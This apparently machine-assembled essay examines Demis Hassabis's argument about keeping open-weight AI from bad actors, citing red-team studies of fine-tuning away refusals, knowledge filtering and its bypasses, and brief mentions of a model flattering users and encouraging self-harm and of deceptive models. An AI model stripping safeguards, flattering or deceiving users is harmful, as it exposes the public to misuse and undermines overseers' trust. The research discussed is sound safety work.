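# Demis Hassabis's good-actors-versus-bad-actors dilemma for open-weight AI

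## What Hassabis has said about open models and bad actors

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and kept running it after Google bought it in 2014. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In interviews over several years, he has returned to the same question about who should get to use powerful AI. Speaking to CNN in June 2025, he asked "how do we restrict access to these systems, powerful systems to bad actors" and still "enable good actors to do many, many amazing things", as Eadicicco and Stewart reported in *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI*. By good actors he means people such as scientists looking for cures, and by bad actors he means anyone from lone individuals to rogue states. Hassabis raised the question as chief executive of Google DeepMind.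 He left that post on 5 August 2026 to become the unit's chair and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

The question is hardest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, whatever their licence. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can refuse a request, watch for misuse or cut a user off. "Open source" strictly means software under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Many open-weight models don't meet that definition, but Hassabis and much of the press call them open source anyway. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Dual-use technology, which Hassabis also calls "dual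 purpose", has both beneficial and harmful uses.

### First reservations

In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Hassabis already had doubts about open release, but he did not tie them to bad actors. Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* reports those doubts without mentioning theft, misuse or repurposing. In it, he praised the open release of a version of AlphaFold, which he considered a key way for AI to bring "digital speed" to science, but said, "It's not the case that open sourcing is a panacea". His reason was that developers should study a system scientifically before deciding when and how to release it, and he described the generative AI of the day as "somewhat toy demonstrations".

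Hassabis spoke about bad actors in February 2024 at Mobile World Congress, the telecoms industry's annual trade show. He said his company had worried about them "from the beginning of DeepMind" and traced Google's AI Principles back to an ethics charter that DeepMind had from its founding. Yong (2024), in *Discover new drugs in months, not years, with AI*, also reports that he asked how to prevent bad actors from "accessing and repurposing these technologies for harm". He wanted governments, large technology companies and civil society to work on that together. Yong does not mention open models in reporting his remarks.

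### The exchange with Dwarkesh Patel

They did come up the same month on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers at length. The transcript, which Patel published as *Demis Hassabis*, contains the fullest version of the argument. Patel asked how Google DeepMind stops rogue actors or foreign agents from stealing its models' weights and fine-tuning them "to do crazy things". Hassabis raised open models himself, dividing the question into two issues: "One is security, one is open source".

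Hassabis was fairly comfortable with DeepMind's security. He thought Google's firewall and cloud protection were the best of any company's, and DeepMind had added its own protections inside its code base. But he expected to need hardened sandboxes (sealed environments for testing a model), perhaps specially secured data centres, and, within three to five years, air gaps, which cut computers off from outside networks. He thought every laboratory working on the most capable models should do the same, since rogue states have a strong incentive to steal weights.

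Then, without prompting, he moved on to open release. He first said that Google DeepMind were "huge proponents of open source and open science" and had published thousands of papers. He listed AlphaFold, the Go-playing program AlphaGo, the weather-prediction system GraphCast and the transformer, the network design underneath today's language models. The list mixes rather different things. The transformer was published as an idea, which others then had to build and train for themselves at their own expense. Releasing a finished set of weights spares the recipient that work, and Hassabis went on to worry about finished systems.

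He limited the worry to what he called "general-purpose foundational technology". He did not explain why, but a narrow model such as GraphCast forecasts the weather whoever runs it, while a general model that can write code and reason about chemistry will do so for a poisoner as well as a pharmacologist. He asked open-source advocates how anyone stops bad actors, ranging from individuals to rogue states, from "taking those same open source systems and repurposing them for harmful ends".

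Hassabis said "I don't know what the answer is to that", and that he hadn't heard a "compelling, clear answer" from people who favour "just open sourcing everything" either. So he thought there had to be "some balance", but that where to strike it was a complex question.

Hassabis's argument commits him to less than it may seem to. He did not ask for a ban on open-weight models or name a level of ability above which developers should withhold the weights. He put the burden of proof on supporters of open release. He also chose a convenient opponent, someone who would release everything and so has to explain what happens when a released model turns out to be useful for making a weapon. A developer who tests each model and releases only the ones that pass can say that it withholds the dangerous ones, which is already a version of Hassabis's "balance". Hassabis and such a developer disagree about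 where to draw the line, and he did not propose one to Patel.

The distinction between theft and open release is sounder. Both have much the same result for whoever ends up with the weights, who can run and fine-tune the model out of the developer's sight. But they are quite different problems for the developer. Money, engineers and air gaps all help protect against theft, whereas open release is a decision to give everyone the weights, so a laboratory with perfect security would still face Hassabis's question about open models.

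Patel then asked how the company would lock the weights away once they became really dangerous, since dozens or hundreds of researchers presumably had access to them. Hassabis replied that collaboration and speed also matter. He wanted independent academics and the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that examine models, to be able to red-team the systems, or deliberately attack them to find faults. Testers need access to the system, he said, "although that's not necessarily the weights". He said that inside the company, only people who needed the weights had access to them. He was in no hurry to go further, because these were still "the early days" of such systems being at risk. Earlier in the conversation he had said that the models of the time were "not dangerous, in my opinion", though in a few years they might be.

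### From Paris to New Delhi

The exchange with Patel does not cover the other half of the question, about the people who ought to have access. Hassabis had discussed it by August 2024, on Google DeepMind's own podcast. *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the Podcast*, a listener's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that he called openness almost always good, except for dual-use technology, where good scientists should keep their access and bad actors should not get any. He also suggested that open models might trail the best ones by about a year.

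At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, he again told Axios that Google was a "huge proponent" of open science and open source, adding that openness "makes progress go faster". He then asked, "How do you stop bad actors repurposing general purpose technology for harmful ends?" The Axios reporter called this the technology's "root ethical dilemma" and wrote that the spread of open-source AI sharpens it. Hassabis added that companies will build agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, because they are useful, and that agents will be "even more powerful in the wrong hands, too".

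About two months later, TIME asked him for a worst case, and he named "the two issues I worry about most" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). The first was access to AI as a dual-purpose technology. He said society has to get it to the people who would cure terrible diseases while keeping it from individuals and rogue nations who would do harm, which he called "a really hard conundrum to solve". The second was the risk from AI itself as it becomes more autonomous, and whether people can stay in charge of it. When Perrigo objected that this was not yet a worst case, Hassabis said that a system built to find cures could end up finding toxins. "If you invert the goals of the system", he said, every good use yields a harmful one.

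That example is hard to reconcile with what he had told Patel. A program that searches for drug molecules can be quite specialised and still have its goals inverted. If that is the danger, some narrow scientific tools are a concern too, and Hassabis has not said how he would identify them.

Hassabis brought up open models later in the same interview, when Perrigo asked whether he had compromised on military uses of AI. When Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis had obtained a promise that Google would not put DeepMind's technology to military use. By 2025 Google was selling AI, including DeepMind's, to the US and Israeli militaries, and in February of that year it had removed a pledge against weapons and surveillance from its published AI policy. Hassabis said he had not compromised. His first reason was that the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take the survival of democratic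 values for granted. His second was that the technology was now widely available. He named DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and Llama, Meta's open-weight family. He said they were perhaps not quite as good as the best closed models, "but they're pretty good", and that after an open release "the whole world can use it for anything".

He then divided AI into what had become a commodity and what was still "bespoke". Google DeepMind would concentrate on bespoke work where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, and he thought helping there was arguably a moral duty. He did not explain how the availability of Llama bears on selling AI to an army. Presumably, Google can no longer keep ordinary AI away from any military by refusing to sell it, so refusing would achieve little. That argument applies only to commodity AI. By his own description, armies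 cannot download the bespoke work, and he defended selling it by citing the dangerous state of the world and the good that such work would do.

The remark also narrows his conundrum. If the whole world can use models of that class for anything, it is too late to restrict access to them, so the question of how to keep powerful AI from bad actors applies only to models better than those already in circulation.

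CNN's interview with Hassabis at the SXSW festival in London in June 2025 began with jobs. The head of Anthropic, a rival AI company, had just warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office work. Hassabis was less worried about that than about bad actors and the lack of guardrails on autonomous systems. Eadicicco and Stewart report that he wanted an international agreement on how people should use AI but thought it was "looking difficult" given the state of geopolitics. Their article does not mention open models.

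Bloomberg's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation* reports that Hassabis raised both worries again in a television interview at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. He named bad actors who repurpose beneficial technology and the technical risks of increasingly autonomous systems, and he asked for "at least minimum standards" across countries. His speech to the summit, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026), covered scientific discovery, guardrails and the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI with all the cognitive abilities of a human. The speech does not mention bad actors or open source, and Bloomberg's report does not discuss open models.

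### One worry of two

Hassabis presents keeping AI from bad actors as one of several problems, not as the core problem of AI. In the TIME, CNN and Bloomberg interviews, he named it alongside loss of control over autonomous systems and did not rank the two. Speaking with Patel, he also worried about models that deceive their makers, and counted deception among the "root node traits that you don't want". When TIME asked what kept him up at night, he answered "international standards and cooperation", and mentioned control and access as issues that society still has to think through.

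Hassabis tied bad actors to open release with Patel, on the August 2024 podcast and in Paris. He was talking about access to powerful AI in general at Mobile World Congress, at SXSW, in India and when he described the conundrum to TIME. Quoting these general statements as attacks on open-weight models overstates how often he has made that case. Keeping bad actors out is also harder with open weights, because the developer can only choose whether to release the model to everyone, while a company with a closed model has at least some means of telling customers apart and can block the bad actors it catches.

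Hassabis's wording has hardly changed. In nearly every version, he says that bad actors "repurpose" technology, which implies that the harm originates in work done for good reasons, including his own company's. He still calls himself a supporter of open science. The remedy he proposes most often is international agreement, though he usually adds that it looks unlikely.

In February 2024, Hassabis described the danger as a few years off. By July 2026, when he published a plan for testing the most advanced models, he was warning that open-source models could have serious cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

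## Why downloadable weights cannot be kept from bad actors, and when that matters

Hassabis has put his challenge to open-source advocates as a question and has never laid out the argument behind it. Written out, it has five premises:

1. General-purpose models are dual-use.
2. Some of the people who would use them intend harm.
3. Published weights reach everyone who wants them.
4. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards.
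5. Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards that the developer built in.

It follows that anyone who publishes the weights of a general-purpose model gives bad actors whatever harmful abilities the model has. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't show that a developer should withhold the model. A small model that can do nothing worse than write scam emails meets all five conditions, and few people would want to withhold it. Hassabis needs the further premise that bad actors could do much more damage with the model than they already can, enough to outweigh the good it would do. Whether that is true depends on how capable the model is and what else bad actors can get.

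The claims about reach, recall and fine-tuning are true of weak and strong models alike. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists broader access and the inability to rescind it among the distinctive properties of open models. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters many casual users according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but anyone who kept a copy can pass it on. Licences also do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

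Hardware does limit who can use the weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that the largest open models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and fine-tune. For those models, they think the risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But they add that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and republish the modified model for people who lack the skill to do it themselves. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report thousands of these "uncensored" versions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

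### What a developer can do about a harmful user

A developer has four main ways to deal with someone using its model for harm, and publishing the weights weakens or removes each of them.

| Step | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The developer trains the model to decline and screens requests and answers with separate filters | The user can undo the training and switch off the filters |
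| Monitor | The developer can check who its customers are and look for patterns of abuse | The developer sees nothing when the model runs on the user's own machine |
| Suspend | The developer closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Patch | The developer changes the model for everyone at once, or withdraws it | The developer publishes a safer version, which a bad actor has no reason to install |

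*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a developer fixing a closed model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published that August, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month.

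Open developers can still do a little to limit misuse. Many people run open models through hosting companies, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with those companies to watch for misuse. A careful bad actor will avoid hosts that do this, though.

Closed models don't reliably keep out bad actors either. Skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Other misuse looks like legitimate use. As Kapoor and colleagues note, asking a model to find security holes in a program is ordinary work for the people who defend it, so a developer that reads every request may still be unable to tell a defender from an attacker. Users can also split a harmful project into parts that each look innocent.

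The weights of closed models can also be stolen, a risk Hassabis discussed with Patel. These models are attractive targets because they are on average more capable than open ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but it is doubtful that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

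Closing a model makes misuse slower and riskier for bad actors, but does not keep them out. It also usually gives the developer another chance to stop them after a failure. How much this helps depends on how good the developer's monitoring is, which outsiders can seldom check.

### The marginal-risk reply

Supporters of open release have a good response to the missing premise about damage. They ask how much harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. Kapoor and colleagues introduced this test for open models in February 2024 and called the added harm marginal risk. To apply it, an analyst names a specific threat, assesses the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties.

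Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They also assessed two cases themselves. For software that finds security holes automatically, they judged the marginal risk of open models low, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable, because open image models let people with no skill make pictures of a chosen victim, and defences looked weak. Later evidence supports their judgement about images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The judgement about security holes concerned the models of early 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues made it conditional on defenders keeping better access to the best tools.

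A simple formula shows how the test works:

*added harm = number of bad actors × extra chance of success × damage per success*

These figures are invented. Suppose 1,000 people each attempt a certain kind of attack once, a successful attack does $10 million of damage, and existing tools give each attacker a 1% chance of success. If a new open model raises that chance to 1.5%, its release adds 1,000 × 0.005 × $10 million, or $50 million, of expected harm.

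Now suppose an equally capable open model was already available. The attackers already had their 1.5% chance, so the second model adds no harm. If the second model is slightly better and raises the chance to 1.6%, the added harm is $10 million.

But if ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly better than the last, and each adds a tenth of a percentage point, the chance of success climbs from 1.5% to 2.5%. Each developer can truthfully say its release added only $10 million, but together they have added $100 million, twice as much as the first model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this kind of build-up, and Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

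The damage term matters as much as the others. If a successful attack causes a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, raising each of 1,000 people's chance of success by one in a million adds $10 billion in expected damage. That is why arguments about open weights so often focus on biology, where the probabilities are hardest to estimate.

By 2026 the test had moved from academic criticism into release procedures. Tse and colleagues decide how much testing an open model needs by comparing it with the best closed ones. A model that beats them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matches them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only a light check. But a model that gets only a light check may still be the best that a poisoner can download, since a closed model that refuses to help is not much of a substitute. Tse and colleagues partly make up for this with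 absolute red lines at which a developer suspends the release. They also set lower danger thresholds for open models, because a single release reaches everyone from casual users to well-funded teams and the developer cannot control who gets it.

The marginal-risk test also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone. The Centre for Future Generations notes that by mid-2025 Anthropic had flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a possible help to weapon-makers, while DeepSeek had published the weights of an updated R1 model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure skill with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. But if they were, the next developer could have published a similar model and claimed almost no marginal risk.

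### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI applied the marginal-risk test before it released gpt-oss. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which is a poor measure of risk when anyone can retrain the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the OpenAI team instead took the role of the bad actor and fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

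Further training easily brought gpt-oss's refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. Making it more capable was harder. In biology, the team gave it web browsing and specialist training data, then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level. A model at the "High" level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other three internal tests. On a set of outside tests, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1.

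The team trained the model on 264 practice hacking challenges, but it improved little. It performed worse than o3 throughout, and neither model could break into the simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the decision to publish depended on whether an attacker could push the model to the High level and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach High. OpenAI also found that another open model already matched or came close to the altered model's scores on most of the biology tests.

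The design is better than what most developers of open models had published by then. It was also strict in one respect, because the team did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, and so probably understated how dangerous they already were and overstated what gpt-oss would add. But Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might have got further. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Petropoulos and colleagues object that its comparison with existing models rests on "a moving target", and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without publishing comparable tests.

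The result applies to one model in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach the High level without any single large jump, and that even small open models may reach it if progress continues. If a model did, OpenAI's method would give a reason to withhold the weights but no way to publish them safely.

### Can a developer leave the dangerous knowledge out?

If fine-tuning can undo refusals, a developer might do better to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For some of the models, they first filtered the training text, using a list of keywords to pick out documents about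 dangerous biology. In one version, a small classifier then rechecked some of the documents the list had caught. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the training run's total computing power.

The filtered models did much worse on a public quiz about biology relevant to weapons, and about as well as before on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times longer than models whose developers had added safeguards after training.

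That is a large improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues say 10,000 steps is not very much. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. They think good training data would be the main obstacle, since the harmless stand-in data and tests they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to make. A simpler way round the filter is to give the model the dangerous information, for instance through a search tool, because a filtered model can still use what it is given. A second kind of safeguard helped with that, but none of their defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

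Filtering worked less well for OpenAI. For gpt-oss, it reused an earlier filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets in the training data. The model still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, possibly because the remaining data was enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filter matter.

Two studies from 2026 took the idea further, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, this made learning medicine about 7,000 times less efficient in computing power, compared with about 30 times for removing documents. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the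 models that worry Hassabis are far larger.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the text and also trained the model at intervals to get worse at predicting medical documents. For a model with about a billion weights, restoring the lost knowledge then took about 2 million tokens of fine-tuning (perhaps fifteen novels), some 20 times the roughly 100,000 tokens (less than one novel) needed after filtering alone. These figures are not directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because *DETER* used smaller models and measured how well they predicted medical text, not how well they answered questions. The figures are still a reason not to call filtered models tamper-proof.

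Filtering works best against harms that require precise and rare knowledge, most clearly biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering does not reliably prevent general bad behaviour, such as abusive language, which a model can produce without specialist facts. Hacking is an even harder case, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit skills in which attack and defence overlap so closely.

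Even where filtering works, it takes the knowledge away from good and bad actors alike, so it does not do what Hassabis asked for. A vaccine researcher who downloads the model finds the same gaps as a terrorist. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed provider could give trusted users' models access to a database of the missing material. That might work, but it is another form of vetted access. Filtering can still let a developer publish the rest of a model with less risk, which is useful to the many good actors who do not need virology.

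### The case for openness

Independent research is the least disputed benefit of open weights. Kapoor and colleagues argue that outsiders need them to study how models work inside and to repeat one another's experiments, which is difficult when companies keep retiring closed models. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Giving the weights privately to approved researchers, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3, is only a partial alternative because copies leak. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, from early 2023, as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce.

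Tse and colleagues argue that open models help defenders. Security teams can adapt an open model and run it on their own machines, so they can respond faster and depend less on a few suppliers. Attackers get the same model, and Tse and colleagues accept that the benefit depends on whether defenders adapt faster. A staged release can give defenders a head start, though this helps only if they can fix what they find before it ends. Citing dual-use risks, Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

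Privacy is a more everyday concern. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' or customers' records to an AI company. Hassabis could accept all of this. Most such work does not need a model that could help to make a weapon, so withholding only the most dangerous models would do little harm to hospitals and banks, at least while weaker ones are good enough.

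The objection about power is harder to answer. Kapoor and colleagues complain that the developers of closed models have "unilateral control" over what counts as acceptable behaviour, and that open weights let other people decide differently. Their complaint concerns what models may do, but it applies more strongly to Hassabis's division of users into good and bad. Somebody has to decide who belongs in which group, and people would disagree about where to put Google's own military customers. A company that sells closed models also has a commercial interest in the answer. Among large American developers, Meta was the steadiest supporter of open weights as of July 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations, but it too had published its newest models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

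One reply is that publishing the weights is also a unilateral decision. A company makes it on behalf of everyone it might harm, and cannot reverse it. Open weights also spread power less widely than their supporters hope. Kapoor and colleagues concede that open weights are unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing power.

Özcan and colleagues propose shared standards under which developers may open a model to the extent that they can show it is safe, with stricter conditions for more capable systems. Most releases would then not require anyone to sort good people from bad, because the tests apply to the model and not its users. Sorting would still be needed for the most capable models, where Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Public bodies could verify users instead of companies,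 which would address the worry about corporate power but would not reassure a dissident whose own government does the verifying.

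## What Google DeepMind has released and what it has withheld

Google DeepMind has handled access to its own models in four ways, which put very different obstacles in front of a bad actor.

| Kind of access | Examples | Who gets the model | What could stop a bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release of science models | AlphaFold 2, CellGemma | Anyone | Only the limits of what the model can do |
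| Weights on request | AlphaFold 3 | Academics whom Google approves | A rejected application |
| Small general models with open weights | Gemma | Anyone | The model's limits, and refusals that the user can train away |
| Closed service | Gemini | Customers, or at first only selected ones | Refusals, monitoring and account closures |

### Science models for anyone

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind published the method and code in 2021. It initially barred commercial use of the weights but lifted the restriction after a few months. DeepMind also ran the model on nearly every known protein, producing about 200 million predicted structures, compared with about 150,000 structures from fifty years of laboratory work. The European Bioinformatics Institute hosts the predictions in a free public database.

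Jonathan Levin, the president of Stanford University, asked Hassabis in 2026 why he had given away AlphaFold's predicted protein structures when they had obvious commercial value. In the transcript published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis agreed that the structures would have been "hugely valuable to keep proprietary". But he thought DeepMind on its own could have done only a small part of what other people would do with them, and he said three million researchers in 190 countries were using AlphaFold. One group that develops drugs for neglected diseases could start from the predicted structures instead of working them out in the laboratory. DeepMind had also trained the first version on public data, so "it only felt right to give back to that community".

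These are reasons to think the release would do a lot of good, but they don't show that it was safe. The safety of the database is fairly easy to defend, since users can only look up structures it already contains. The weights let anyone run the model on a new sequence, including a toxin's, and DeepMind has no way to stop them. The main protection is that knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards a weapon, and a poisoner would still have to make the substance and deliver it.

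CellGemma, which Google DeepMind released on 1 December 2026, is a closer case. It predicts how human cells respond to drugs and to changes in their genes. According to Ortiz (2026), in *New Google open model speeds cancer research*, Google trained it on more than 564 million cell states, and it runs on a single workstation graphics card. Google DeepMind tested it on a problem with CAR T cells, which are immune cells that doctors engineer to attack tumours. They can only attack cancer cells that show enough of a marker on their surface. The company used CellGemma to run over a million simulations, covering nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs, to look for ways to make tumour cells show more of one such marker. In the laboratory, several of the drugs it identified raised the marker on thyroid cancer cells. CAR T cells could not eliminate these cancer cells alone, but they could when the cancer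 cells were treated with the drugs first.

That is a good result, although it comes from cells in a dish and from Google's own account. The search that produced it is also the kind Hassabis had in mind when he told TIME that inverting a system's goals turns a good use into a harmful one. A program that screens thousands of compounds for a helpful effect on cells could in principle screen them for a damaging one. CellGemma's narrow purpose is therefore not enough to make it safe, although it may be poor at finding harmful compounds, and toxic chemicals are already easy to find in textbooks.

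### AlphaFold 3 and the application form

Google DeepMind released less of AlphaFold 3 than of the previous version. The new model also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet spun out of DeepMind and that Hassabis also runs. They published the paper in *Nature* in May 2024 without the code. Scientists could use the model through a free website, but only for non-commercial work and with a daily limit on predictions.

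More than a thousand researchers signed a letter of protest to the journal, arguing that nobody could properly check or build on the work without the code. Google DeepMind soon promised to release it within six months. In November 2024 it published the code for non-commercial use and offered the weights to academics who applied for them.

In theory, this kind of vetted access is what Hassabis is looking for, because it lets a developer give weights to good actors and refuse bad ones. In practice, the conditions were mostly about the applicant's employer and purpose. They kept out drug companies and would probably deter an anonymous individual, but a malicious scientist with a university post could meet them. Google DeepMind had consulted more than 50 outside experts, including biosecurity specialists. But when *Nature* asked about the limits on access, Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the company's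 scientific work, said they balanced helping scientists with protecting Isomorphic's drug business.

The restriction also did not remain an effective barrier for long. The start-up Chai Discovery published Chai-1, a similar model with downloadable weights, in September 2024, four months after the *Nature* paper. MIT researchers followed in November with Boltz-1, which companies could also use. Both teams reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's, so a bad actor whom Google turned down in November could have downloaded a substitute that month. The teams could build their models because the *Nature* paper described the method in detail, even though Google DeepMind had withheld the finished system.

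### Gemma and the one-year lag

Gemma is a family of small general-purpose models whose weights Google has published since February 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the first Gemma models handled only text and launched only in English, while Gemini, Google's closed family, also handled images and sound and worked in many languages.

Gemma has since become much more capable and popular. Gemma 4 came out in April 2026 in sizes up to 31 billion weights, and Google added a version for laptops in June (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*). Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) reported over 400 million total downloads and more than 100,000 altered versions. By 20 August, downloads had passed one billion (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026, *Inside the Gemmaverse*). These figures don't show how many people use Gemma, because one programmer or automated system can download the same model many times.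 But people have plainly used their freedom to alter the weights. Google's examples include state licensing in Ukraine and a project covering India's 22 official languages.

Hassabis described a rule for releases like these in the Google DeepMind podcast episode *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (2024). He considered openness fine at the time, but thought it could become dangerous in two to four years, or once AI systems acted more on their own. Since nobody can take back published weights, he suggested that laboratories might release the weights only of models about a year behind the frontier, a description that roughly fitted Gemma.

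A delay has some value. For a year, the developer can watch what people try to do with the closed model, and outside testers can look for dangers. If they find something bad, the developer can decide not to release an open-weight equivalent. Software companies can also use the time to fix security holes found with the closed model. The delay helps much less against biological weapons, because nobody can make people resistant to them in a year.

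It is unclear whether Gemma 4 kept to the rule. Google built it from the same research and training infrastructure as Gemini 3, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. Gemini 3 had come out less than five months earlier, in November 2025. But with 31 billion weights, Gemma 4 is presumably weaker than Gemini 3. If so, it matches an older closed model, and the lag is longer than five months.

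Hassabis gave his own estimate a few weeks after the release, in an interview at the start-up investor Y Combinator. In the transcript, StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), he said that half a year to a year after a frontier model comes out, Google has its abilities in "really tiny almost edge models", meaning models small enough for phones and similar devices. He added that Gemma 4 shares some of the benefit. Google kept to the rule if the right figure is a year, but halved the delay if it is six months. The lag probably also varies by subject, because a small model has less room to store rare facts, which matter more in biology than in coding.

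Google's researchers are very good at distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one, and Hassabis told Y Combinator that he saw no theoretical limit to it yet. That is a problem for his rule, because a company can't count on its open models staying weak just because they are small. As it gets better at distillation, it has to wait longer to release them if it wants to preserve a year's gap.

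An open model released a year behind the frontier is also only as safe as the frontier models of a year earlier. In August 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a closed model, had reached its early-warning threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is deliberately set below the level the company considers dangerous. If a one-year delay were the only condition, Google could have released the weights of a model with the same abilities in August 2026, just as Hassabis's period of two to four years began. His later forecasts also fall in that period. In May 2026 Fast Company Middle East reported his prediction that AI could accelerate threats from these weapons within a year to 18 months.

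### Testing the model instead of counting months

Google DeepMind already has a more sensible test for releasing a model's weights than the model's age. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, for example by helping someone build a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. When a model reaches one of these levels, the framework calls for stronger security around its weights, and publishing them would defeat that security. The framework therefore gives Google a reason to keep such a model closed however old it is, and to publish a harmless one without waiting a year.

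How well this works depends on the tests. Before releasing Gemma 3 in March 2025, Google used multiple-choice questions to test the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and judged that knowledge to be low. This test was probably enough for a model of that size and date. But multiple-choice questions do not show what a bad actor could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, which OpenAI later tried to find out for gpt-oss.

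Others in the industry think holding open models back is a mistake. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in July 2026 that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models". According to Benzinga's *Demis Hassabis Backs Jensen Huang's AI Vision* (2026), he said open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, spread innovation and give countries control over their own AI. Under a one-year rule, a government that won't send its data to an American company has to make do with last year's abilities. So does a security team that must run its tools on its own machines, even if attackers have found a way to use the newest closed model.

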